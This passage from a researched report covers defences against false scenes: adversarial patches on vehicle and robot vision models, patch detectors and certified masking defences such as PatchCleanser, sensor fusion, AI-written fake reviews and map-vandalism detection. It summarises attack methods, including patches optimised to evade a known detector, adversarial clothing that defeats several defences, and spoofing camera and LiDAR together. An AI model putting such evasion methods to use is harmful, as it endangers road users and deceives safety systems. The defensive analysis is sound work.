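| Jedi | 68.9% | 65.2% | 89.1% |
| ObjectSeeker | 67.4% | 57.6% | Not applicable |
| NAPGuard | 65.9% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

These figures are accuracies, so they combine missed patches with false alarms on clean images. If a test used equal numbers of patched and clean images, a detector could reach 90% by missing a fifth of the patches and raising no false alarms, or by misclassifying a tenth of each. The difference matters greatly in use because almost every image a car's camera records is clean. Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe SpaNN's false-alarm rate as very low.

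### Patches the detector hasn't encountered

A detector can be almost perfect on familiar patches and much worse on new ones. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to separate clean pictures from pictures with one of ten patches. When tested on the same patch used in training, their best combination classified about 99% of pictures correctly. On the other nine patches, the best average accuracy was 79.9% for one photo collection and 76.9% for another. Adding camera-like noise lowered these figures by 5 to 6 percentage points. They warn that the 99% result can give "a false sense of security", since nobody can predict which patches attackers will use next.

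This may also explain why NAPGuard, which came last in the table, did well in another study. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 94,000 images and found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately. But the area it marked overlapped the real patch by 77% for one conventional design and by only 35% for a natural-looking one made with an image generator. The INRIA test in the table used this kind of natural-looking patch.

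Zheng and colleagues think natural-looking patches escape detection because they don't resemble the ones that developers used to train the defences. Researchers had assumed that the cause was less fine detail, but the team measured the detail and found little difference. Retraining three defences on a more varied collection of patches improved the detection of people by about 15 percentage points on average. On a patch design outside that collection, the gain ranged from 4 points for one defence to 67 for another.

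The natural-looking patches, which were the hardest to detect, also did the least damage. Without any defence, the models' average precision for detecting people was 71% to 73% with two natural-looking designs, compared with 34% to 44% with three conventional ones.

Detecting and removing patches doesn't always help. A defence called PAD did well on digital images, but when Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture. It also took about half a minute per image, which is far too long for use in a moving car.

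*Detect and Suppress* (2026) shows how much harm unnecessary intervention can do. The researchers put a picture of a robot gripper into the camera images of π0.5, a model that controls robots. In the more damaging of two settings, the robot then completed 4.4% of its tasks. Suppressing the model's response to the picture whenever a detector found it raised the completion rate to 33.6%, but suppressing that response all the time, without a detector, reduced the rate to zero. The researchers had trained the detector on this picture, so the 33.6% may not carry over to a new one.

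### Attackers who know the detector

If attackers have a copy of the detector, they can include it in their calculation. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN this way, using the loss

$$L_a(p)=(1-\gamma)\,L(p)+\gamma\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is low when patch $p$ hides its target, $D(p)$ is SpaNN's average detection score, and $\gamma$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. As they increased $\gamma$, SpaNN missed more patches, but the patches lost their effect on the model even faster. An attacker who escaped detection therefore had a patch that did little. This is a good result for a defence, although it covers only one way of combining the two aims.

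Other defences are easier to avoid. One smooths any area where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so an attacker can compute a smoother patch. Zheng and colleagues found that Jedi, which looks for areas of high entropy, was harder to avoid because a patch with low entropy has less effect on the model.

A defence that works against one adversarial patch may fail against a larger one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested a defence that limits strong responses inside the model. Against a patch of the usual size, the defended model's average precision stayed above 53%, compared with 37% without the defence. The defence no longer helped when they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and as high and designed it with the defence in mind.

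They then used several defended models to compute a pattern, printed it on a shirt and trousers, and filmed two actors turning around in the outfit. Without a defence, the detector missed the actors in 96% of images. With each of nine defences, including Jedi and NAPGuard, it still missed them in more than 64%. All these tests used the same underlying detector, so another model might detect the actors. People can easily notice the clothes, so human observers are a possible safeguard.

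### What people notice

People can easily spot a conventional patch when asked to look for one. In *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020), participants flagged 94% of pictures containing patches like the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, but only 37% of pictures containing patches with a more natural design. They also flagged 12% of unaltered pictures, so some of the 37% were probably lucky guesses. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered pictures with clean ones side by side. They picked out 94.5% of one type of patch and 4.2% of a type designed to be barely visible.

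Drivers don't have a clean picture to compare with what they see, and they aren't looking for patches. Evidence on whether they react is mixed. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), a physical patch led to a takeover rate of 80%, while faint patches added digitally to the video were almost imperceptible. Participants in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) rated road patches that looked like light dirt as harmless as clean road. Both studies used recorded or altered driving scenes, so they don't show how quickly a driver would react on a real road.

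People can also notice a change without suspecting an attack. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, showed 100 American car owners pictures of an altered stop sign and of a road with a dirty patch. The participants could tell that both differed from the clean versions. They then watched a simulated car either miss the stop sign or swerve off course and hit a truck. Most wanted to take control, but they didn't believe anyone had caused the error deliberately, and some explained the dirty road as ice or water. Noticing that something is wrong may be enough to make a driver brake, but a driver who blames the weather won't report the patch, so it will remain a danger to other cars.

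Researchers often use formulas instead of people to estimate how noticeable an attack is. In *Avara* (2024), Ma, Zhang and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 60 people in a virtual-reality car as they passed altered stop signs. The standard formulas, which are based on how much the pixels change, didn't accurately predict what the drivers noticed. A paper that relies on such a formula to call its patch inconspicuous therefore hasn't shown that drivers would overlook it.

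### Reviews written by AI

A real customer can ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint, and a paid reviewer can write a false review by hand, so spotting AI-written reviews is different from spotting false ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested only whether readers could tell who had written a review. They mixed 25 real Amazon reviews of household products with 25 that ChatGPT had written to imitate the length, tone and mistakes of real ones.

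The 288 British participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They identified only 35.8% of the AI-written reviews. Seven language models scored between 36% and 50%, and together they identified 9% of the AI-written reviews. Grok-3 scored 50% by labelling every review as real. The ChatGPT model that had written the fake reviews identified them in about one of 75 attempts.

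People were suspicious of enthusiastic reviews, so they caught more of the fake five-star reviews but also rejected more of the genuine ones. Fake negative reviews fooled them more easily. That helps extortionists who threaten businesses with one-star reviews.

The models date from early 2025 and had no special training for the task, so the results don't show what a dedicated detector or a newer model could do. Meng and colleagues cite earlier research in which a specially trained model did well, but also studies suggesting that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

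An account's behaviour can reveal a fake even when its text looks normal. Each of the alleged "Lance Smith" reviews might have looked plausible alone, but one customer is very unlikely to have hired 29 electricians across the country within about a month. Accounts that share a device, post within minutes of each other or review the same group of unrelated firms would also look suspicious. A better chatbot wouldn't help an attacker hide these patterns, because they don't depend on the reviews' wording. The attacker would have to create more accounts and use each one less.

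Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need reliable proof of purchase. Amazon can check its own sales records, but a map service usually has no record of whether someone paid a locksmith.

### What account history adds on OpenStreetMap

Research on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, has measured how much an account's history helps detect vandalism. In *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022) built Ovid, which detects vandalism in changesets, the groups of edits that one user submits together. Earlier vandalism on the map included a fake town in the ocean, the deletion of much of Munich and a street renamed as an advertisement.

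Ovid uses features of the changeset, such as the area it covers, how many objects it deletes and the length of the user's comment. It also uses the account's age and number of past contributions. For each edited object, it uses features such as how many people have edited it before and whether its name has changed. A neural network gives more weight to the edits that seem most relevant, so one offensive street name can stand out among many harmless changes.

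The researchers trained Ovid on changesets from 2014 to 2019 that other volunteers had reversed as vandalism, along with an equal number of ordinary ones. They tested it on examples from the same collection and on a separate set that volunteers had identified by hand. They also removed parts of the information to measure how much each contributed.

| Information available to Ovid | Accuracy, reversed edits | Accuracy, hand-identified edits |
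|---|---|---|
| All | 81.4% | 70.1% |
| All except account history | 72.3% | 54.5% |
| Account history only | 77.6% | 64.1% |

On both tests, account history alone was more useful than everything else combined. Without it, Ovid was barely better than guessing on the hand-identified edits. Account history is also hard to fake, because an attacker has to maintain an account for weeks or months before using it. But an honest newcomer correcting the name of their own street has no history either.

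### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Half of the changesets in each of Ovid's test sets were vandalism. False entries are usually a much smaller share of a real map, so with the same error rates, a far higher proportion of alarms would be false.

Suppose that a map has a million business listings and 1% of them are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine listings. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine businesses. Of its 19,400 flags, the share that are correct is

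$$\frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500+9{,}900}\approx 0.49$$

or 49%. The detector is right about 99% of all listings, yet slightly more than half of its accusations are false. The result depends heavily on how common fakes are.

| Share of listings that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine listings flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

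Fake listings are more common among locksmiths than among libraries, so a locksmith listing that a detector flags as fake is more likely to be fake than a flagged library listing, if the detector is equally accurate for both. It may be less accurate for locksmiths, because honest locksmiths share many features with fake ones.

The same arithmetic applies to Ovid. On the reversed edits, it caught 83% of the vandalism and 80% of its flags were correct, so it wrongly flagged about 20% of the ordinary changesets. If only 1% of changesets were vandalism, about 4% of its flags would be correct. Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that a stricter setting could be used to block edits automatically, with 97% of flags correct but only 20% of vandalism caught. At the same 1% rate of vandalism, roughly three in four of the edits it blocked would be legitimate.

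If the map company removed every flagged listing automatically, 9,900 honest businesses would have to appeal to get their listings back. Some owners wouldn't notice the removal, or would give up. If 60% of them appealed and won, the company would record 5,940 mistakes and never learn about the other 3,960. Google's removal totals don't include even this partial count of mistakes.

Having people check each flag first would protect more of these businesses, but at 15 minutes per listing it would take 4,850 hours. A second automatic check could reduce the work. If it confirmed 90% of the flagged fakes and 5% of the flagged genuine listings, 8,550 fakes and 495 genuine businesses would remain flagged, so about 95% of those flags would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 1,450 of the original 10,000 fakes.

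A second check has to use different evidence from the first. If both checks treat an internet phone number as a sign of fraud, an honest locksmith who fails one will probably fail the other. Human reviewers also miss some errors, as Mapbox found when an antisemitic label appeared on its maps.

False alarms are an even bigger problem for a car, because attacks are so rare. If a patch detector checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones, it raises an average of 36 false alarms an hour. Many would come in bursts, because neighbouring images are similar. The car could ignore alarms that last only one or two images, but it can't brake for every burst.

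### A normal sign in the wrong place

None of the image detectors would help with the prankster's standard "30" sign, and training them on more patches would make no difference, because the sign has no patch. Its texture is normal, and it influences the model for the same reason as any other sign. Masking it changes the output, but so would masking a genuine sign.

Some deceptive objects can fool people as well as AI systems without being perfect copies. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) reshaped a traffic cone to hide it from both kinds of sensor. People found it no more suspicious than a normal cone, and less suspicious than some ordinary broken ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake signs on 121 people, and 68% took one design for a stop sign because it contained the word "STOP". Comparing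 the model's answer with a person's wouldn't reliably expose that sign, since the two would usually match.

The remaining clue is a conflict between the sign and the map. Suppose the authorities change 1,000 speed limits in a year and pranksters put up two false signs. A system that flags every difference between a sign and the map would flag 1,002 signs, of which two are false. The arithmetic is the same as for the listings. The system would detect both false signs, but a car that ignored every flagged sign would disregard the real limit at 1,000 of them.

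Conflicting data can also show that a reading is wrong without showing why. Readings from neighbouring weather stations gave strong evidence that the temperature spikes at Charles de Gaulle airport weren't real, but they didn't show whether the cause was tampering or a faulty sensor. Sometimes deception produces no conflict. Checking which phones have been near each other could expose simulated cars on Waze, but it would probably have missed the 99 real phones in Simon Weckert's cart.

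### Discovery after the damage

A patch detector can work on a single image, but most conflicting evidence takes longer to arrive. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers the last 50 metres to a false sign in 3.6 seconds, while a road inspector's report exposing the sign may come the following week.

Behavioural evidence is slow because a pattern takes several reviews to emerge. The first review by "Lance Smith" looked like an ordinary customer's review of an electrician, and the pattern appeared only as he posted more. If a service waits for five implausible reviews before suspending an account, people may already have relied on the first four. If it waits for only two, it will suspend more genuine customers who have moved house or manage several properties.

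The decisive evidence that a listed shop is invented may come from a customer who goes there, but it can come too late. One man had already paid by the time he found a doughnut shop at his electrician's address.

Late discovery also affects detectors trained on past edits. When training Ovid, Tempelmeier and Demidova could label a changeset as vandalism only if another volunteer had noticed and reversed it, and they drew their ordinary examples at random from the rest. They reasonably assume that little undiscovered vandalism remained among those. But any that did was probably the most convincing, and Ovid was trained to treat it as honest editing.

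## What counts as a defence when the observed scene itself is false?

A defender who can't reliably detect a false scene has other options. A developer can make the model harder to mislead or compare its reading with other evidence. A company or road authority can make that evidence harder to fake, and anyone who runs such a system can limit the damage when a falsehood gets through. Making the model harder to mislead helps against adversarial patches, but not against a standard speed-limit sign that a prankster has put on the wrong street.

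### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a model more resistant. Developers compute attacks against the model while they train it, label the altered images correctly and add them to the training data. The model then makes fewer mistakes on similar attacks, but computing the attacks takes a long time, and a different attack may still work.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* tested defences against objects reshaped so that neither camera nor LiDAR would detect them. Adding such objects to the camera model's training data reduced the attack's success rate to 69%. Computing new attacks throughout training reduced it only to 95%, possibly because the researchers had to use a weak version of the attack to save time. The best filter they tried, which smooths the sensor data, reduced it to 66%. They warn that attackers can adapt to such filters.

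### How PatchCleanser removes a patch it can't find

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), the best-known one for patches, covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and works with any image classifier.

The defender first assumes a maximum patch size. For a patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the area of a 224-by-224 image, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. The distance $s$ between neighbouring masks and the width $m$ of each mask are

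$$s=\left\lceil\frac{224-32+1}{6}\right\rceil=33\qquad\qquad m=32+33-1=64$$

The masks overlap enough that a patch of the assumed size fits completely inside at least one of them, wherever the attacker puts it.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". In the first round, PatchCleanser makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and classifies them all. If every copy gets the same label, it returns that label. Here, 34 copies get "speed limit", but two get "stop" because their masks hide the patch.

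The second round tests the labels that differ from the majority. PatchCleanser keeps one of the two masks that produced "stop" and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. The patch is already hidden, so the extra mask only covers more of the sign, and the classifier should output "stop" every time. PatchCleanser accepts a minority label if all 36 outputs match it.

An attacker might try to exploit this by designing the patch so that one copy whose mask misses it gets a different wrong label, such as "yield". But one of the second masks will hide the patch and change the answer to "stop", so PatchCleanser will reject "yield". If no minority label passes, PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

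The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does, PatchCleanser can't return a wrong label in any of the three possible ways:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask hides the patch and produces the correct one.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because at least one of the second masks hides the patch.
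- PatchCleanser can't fall back on a wrong majority label, because the correct label would then be in the minority and would pass the second round.

The argument doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, so it holds however clever the attacker is and whether or not they know about the defence.

Xiang and colleagues checked the condition on test images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. It held for 62.1% of the images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. The defence only slightly reduced the model's accuracy on images without a patch, from 84.8% to 83.9%.

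### The limits of the guarantee

The proof covers only patches up to the assumed size. An attacker can print a larger one, and any patch looks larger as a car approaches. One that is 32 pixels wide at 20 metres is 64 pixels wide at 10 metres. The defender can assume a larger patch, but then needs larger masks, which hide more of the image. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% against one half the width of the image. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. In a test on 500 images, the certified share was 63.2% for a single 2% patch and 45.8% for two 1% patches.

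It is also slow. The most accurate setting took 0.67 seconds per image, enough time for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to travel about 9 metres. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of images.

These tests used pictures with one main object. A distant road sign may be smaller than a mask, and then one of the masks will hide the whole sign and the proof's condition will fail.

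Later researchers have tried to make the method faster or extend it. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies the two rounds to the model's intermediate calculations as well as to the image, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts them to pictures with several labels. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the model's top few answers. This weaker guarantee wouldn't help much if a car had to choose between "stop" and "speed limit".

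The table compares the main results on ImageNet. They cover different guarantees, so a higher figure doesn't always mean a better defence.

| Defence | Patch | Certified share | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, 2021 | 2% of the image | 62.1% | The correct label |
| CertMask, 2025 | 2% of the image | 75.5% | The correct label, with a gap in the argument |
| HiCert, 2025 | 2% of the image | 73.6% | The correct label or a warning |
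| MRCert, 2026 | 16 pixels wide | 35.1% | The correct label for an image that already has a patch |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure for recovering the correct label, 75.5%, using a single round of masks. Each possible patch lies inside exactly six masks, so if the other masked copies all get the same wrong label, the correct label appears six times. The method returns a label that appears exactly six times and otherwise takes the majority. But the paper's theorems cover where to put the masks, not this voting rule. If an attacker lets one more copy get the correct label, that label appears seven times and the wrong majority can win. I would therefore treat the 75.5% as promising but not guaranteed. The method may also need a lot of computation, since the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting.

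HiCert, the method in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), detects patches instead of recovering the correct label. Detection is easier to certify, but an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose. A driverless car then needs another way to decide what to do.

PatchCleanser's test also has to start from a clean image. A camera in use may already have a patch in view, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier masking defences can never certify such an image if the patch has fooled the model. Those defences require every masked copy to get the same label as the original image, but the mask that hides the patch changes the label back. MRCert uses different tests for clean and patched images, with up to four masks at once. The 35.1% is low and the patch is small, but this certificate is closer to what a car needs because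 it applies to the image the camera captures.

In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) extended masking to models that control robots. A robot's movements vary slightly from one masked image to the next, so the method accepts small differences, with a limit based on how much the movements vary without an attack. It worked against patches in simulated and real-world tests. The certificate means that the movements are close to those the robot would have made with the patch hidden, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the robot will complete the task. When no movement passes the test, the method returns its best guess without a certificate, so the designer has to decide whether the robot should continue or stop.

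All these guarantees compare the model's answer with the one it would give without the patch. They assume there is a true scene underneath. If the whole sign is false, hiding it leaves an empty pole or a bare verge, and the model can't recover the council's real speed limit from that.

### Comparing sensors

Cars with several sensors can compare what each one records, a technique called sensor fusion. *SoK*, the 2026 review of attacks on vehicle perception, describes two main kinds. In late fusion, separate models produce lists of objects from the camera and the LiDAR, and software matches the lists. In early fusion, the software combines the data before looking for objects, for example by attaching the colour of each camera pixel to the matching LiDAR point.

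Fusing camera and LiDAR data should help against an image of a person projected onto the road, because the LiDAR will detect a flat surface there. It helps much less against a sign showing a false speed limit, because LiDAR can detect a sign-shaped object on a pole but captures little of what is painted on it.

A single object can also fool both sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* describes a traffic cone reshaped to alter both the camera image and the LiDAR points. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 kilometres per hour, and never hit a normal one. In tests with 3D-printed objects, a real LiDAR missed the object in 107 of 108 frames, and both sensors missed it in 85% to 90% of positions in a miniature setup. The team didn't test a full-sized car on a road, and they knew the details of the models they were attacking.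 The objects worked about 75% of the time on fusion systems they hadn't been designed for.

An attacker may not need those details. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the description of a pedestrian-like figure, and kept the changes that made two detectors less confident. They then digitally inserted the resulting figures into recordings of real streets. A camera detector missed 68% of the figures, and a detector that combined camera and LiDAR missed 96%. Both detectors failed together on 64% of these figures, compared with only 1% of ordinary generated figures.

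The high rate for the combined detector should be read with some caution, because the detector already missed 20% of the ordinary figures and a detection counted only if its 3D box closely matched the figure's true position. A car might well brake for a box slightly out of place. Nobody has built one of these figures and tested it in front of a real car.

Other attacks give different sensors matching evidence of something that isn't there. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, in which false LiDAR points are consistent with an object the camera has detected. This works because a single camera image shows an object's direction much better than its distance. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposed faking both signals, with an infrared projector for the camera and a second device for the LiDAR. The test model detected the false car or pedestrian in 85.5% of 400 scenes.

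Khan and Hasan got that figure by inserting realistic objects directly into the data rather than using a projector and a LiDAR spoofer, so the experiment assumes that both devices work perfectly and are aimed at the same spot. The figure is therefore not the success rate of a roadside attack. The experiment shows that a consistent fake is likely to get through, but producing one beside a moving car may be much harder.

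Combining sensor data can spread an error from one sensor to another. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that moderately distorting only the camera image badly degraded models that also used radar, because the altered image could dominate the combined data. The car can use radar as a check only if it compares the radar's own result with the camera's before combining them.

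Comparing the outputs of two models can sometimes reveal an attack, even when both use the same camera. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers drove towards a printed stop sign designed to fool an object detector. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign, and the disagreement exposed the attack. If someone put up an ordinary stop sign without permission, both models would detect it, so comparing them would not reveal the deception.

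Cars can also compare observations with each other by radio. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that this fails when no other car is in range, and that adding more sensors of the same type doesn't help if the attack is designed for that type.

### Maps, and roads that have changed

A stored map is useful because it usually predates the attack. If the map gives a limit of 50 and a new sign says 80, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the sign. Spatial memorisation is less useful here, because it can preserve a false sign as well as a real one.

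The map fails as a check when the road has really changed. For *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2022) searched for examples in thousands of hours of recordings from a fleet of automated vehicles, made over more than nine months. In one, road workers had removed the old lane markings, but the map still showed those lanes. Such changes were rare enough that Lambert and Hays trained their detection models mainly on maps they had altered themselves, though the models also worked on real changes.

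Models that detect a disagreement between a car's map and the observed scene don't determine which is wrong, and a car that always trusted its map would drive into newly closed lanes. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* distinguishes detecting a change in one drive from comparing several drives, but neither method exposes a false sign that stays in place.

### What independence is worth

Suppose that a map company checks a new speed limit against three sources, and an attacker can fake each one with probability 0.2. If the sources are independent, the chance of faking all three is

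$$0.2\times0.2\times0.2=0.008$$

or 0.8%. If two of the sources simply copy the third, the attacker has to fake only one, and the chance is 20%. The company sees three matching sources in both cases, but the agreement is 25 times as likely to be faked when two of them are copies.

The benefit also depends on how many sources have to agree. In the table, each independent source confirms a genuine change with probability 0.9.

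| The company accepts a change if | False change accepted, independent sources | False change accepted, two copies | Genuine change accepted, independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any source confirms it | 48.8% | 20% | 99.9% |
| At least two confirm it | 10.4% | 20% | 97.2% |
| All three confirm it | 0.8% | 20% | 72.9% |

Requiring all three sources gives the best protection, but the company then rejects more than a quarter of genuine changes. Two out of three is a reasonable compromise for an ordinary speed limit. For an increase from 50 to 80, the company might prefer to wait for the third.

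In practice, sources are usually only partly independent. A camera and a LiDAR on the same car use different physics but observe the same reshaped cone. Two navigation apps may look independent although one imports the other's reports. Separate weather stations are more independent, and the neighbours of the Paris sensor were good evidence because someone would have had to visit and heat each of them too. To judge independence, the company needs to ask how an attacker would fake each source and whether one action would fake them all.

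### Making a false scene more expensive

Sending an inspector is one of the strongest checks on a business listing, since the usual business verification can often be completed from far away. Visiting every business would be very expensive, but random visits can work against large frauds. Suppose that inspectors visit 2% of listings each month. Someone with a single fake shop has a 2% chance of a visit. Someone with 50 has a

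$$1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$$

or 64% chance that an inspector visits at least one of them. If the company can link the 50 listings through a shared phone system or account, one visit can bring them all down. Inspection does much less about a false road sign that a prankster puts up on Friday night and removes on Sunday.

Digital signatures would make road signs harder to forge. A road authority could print a code on each sign containing its message, location, direction and expiry date, along with a digital signature that only the authority can produce. A car could then reject a forged code and, if it knew its own position, a genuine code copied to another street.

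The code would be better at confirming genuine signs than at exposing false ones. A sign without a code could still be genuine, because old signs would remain in use for years and a police officer at a flooded road may have only a handwritten board. A car that ignored all such signs would be dangerous. Even a valid code wouldn't prove that a sign is where it should be, since a vandal could turn a genuine sign to face a side road without changing the code.

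A digital registry of traffic rules lets a car check a sign against a source that doesn't depend on signs, provided the registry is compiled from the council's traffic orders. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require traffic authorities to provide these orders in digital form. If a car sees a 30 mph sign and the registry has a 30 mph order for that street, an attacker would have had to deceive the council as well. If a contractor compiles the registry by photographing signs instead, it will include any false signs they photograph. It also has to be current, and a crew repairing a burst water main will close the road before anyone updates the registry.

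A signature that a camera adds at the moment of capture is evidence about the device, not about whether the scene is genuine. The same is true of a collocation edge, which records that two phones were near each other. A false satellite signal can make the camera record the wrong location, and the camera may have been pointed at a screen. After discovering a fraud, the company can still use the signature to find every other picture from the same device and stop accepting new ones.

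### Limiting the harm of a false belief

A car doesn't have to determine whether a sign is genuine if it can choose an action that is safe either way. If the map shows a limit of 50 km/h and the sign shows 30, the car can drive at 30. Over 500 metres, this takes 60 seconds instead of 36, so a false sign delays the passenger by 24 seconds. If the sign shows 80, the car can stay at 50, because obeying a false 80 sign would give it 2.56 times as much kinetic energy in a crash.

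Following the lower limit is not always safe. A car that slows sharply on a motorway may cause a collision behind it, so it should slow gradually and treat a very low limit there as more likely to be false.

The car can also ask a remote operator, who may recognise that a sign is in an odd place. But an operator who has only the car's camera feed can be fooled by the same forgery. Operators help much more if they can call the road authority or look up a planned closure. Even then, a car approaching a stop sign doesn't have time to wait for an answer.

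Operators of maps and databases have more time to check information. If users catch half of the remaining false edits each day, delaying changes by three days would let only 12.5% of the false edits reach the public map. Reports of real closures would also appear late, so using the same delay for every kind of edit makes little sense. The operator could show an unconfirmed closure immediately as a warning, but wait before changing the phone number of a long-established business.

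If a false change goes live, the company needs to be able to reverse it. Keeping the old value makes this easy for a single edit, but when an error has affected many entries, the company also needs records of their sources. Suppose a survey camera is found to have recorded the wrong position for a week. If each entry lists the pictures it came from, the company can withdraw and recheck everything that depends on that camera. Without those records, it would have to search the whole map. It should also tell other companies that copied the entries, or the error will remain in their products.

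Correcting the record doesn't reverse payments, such as Polymarket's payouts or a deposit to a fake bicycle shop. AI systems therefore need stronger evidence for actions they can't undo. An AI assistant might recommend a shop based on one listing, but it should look for independent confirmation before sending the shop money.

### A cautious system is easier to stop

Attackers can also exploit a system's caution. Activists stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and a car that stops whenever its sensors disagree or its patch detector raises an alarm would be just as easy to halt.

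A simple calculation shows why this is hard to avoid. Let $p$ be the probability that a "road closed" sign is genuine, $H$ the expected harm of ignoring a genuine one, and $C$ the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is the better choice if

$$pH>(1-p)C\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If ignoring a real closure is 100 times as bad as stopping for a false one, the car should obey whenever the sign has more than about a 1% chance of being genuine. An attacker can therefore stop the car with a poor forgery.

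The designer can reduce $C$ instead of making the car bolder. A car that pulls over, lets other traffic pass and gets help within two minutes causes much less disruption than one that blocks a lane for an hour. The car could also take another route if there is one. These measures make the prank less rewarding, though 50 cars pulled over on the same street would still be a problem.

The harm caused by stopping also depends on who is delayed. A passenger may lose a few minutes, but a stopped car can block a fire engine. If caution benefits some people and harms others, a company that considers only its own passengers will misjudge how cautious its cars should be.

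### What vehicle-security rules cover

Vehicle-security rules mainly address intrusions into a car's computers and communications. UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, requires manufacturers to assess and manage cyber risks. Its list of threats includes forged satellite-navigation messages, Sybil attacks that simulate traffic by faking other vehicles, and physical tampering with a sensor. The list doesn't include false road signs, printed patches or projected images. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, so an approval authority could ask about these attacks, but the regulation sets no specific test for them.

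A car could satisfy two newer vehicle rules and still misread a stop sign with a sticker on it. The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, which took effect in March 2025, restricts certain hardware and software with links to China or Russia. China's mandatory standard GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026, sets technical requirements for external connections, communications, software updates and data.

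The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires high-risk AI systems to be protected against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements don't apply directly to cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law, although the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under that law. Even then, the wording fits a patch computed to fool the model better than it fits a standard sign placed on the wrong street, which the model reads correctly.
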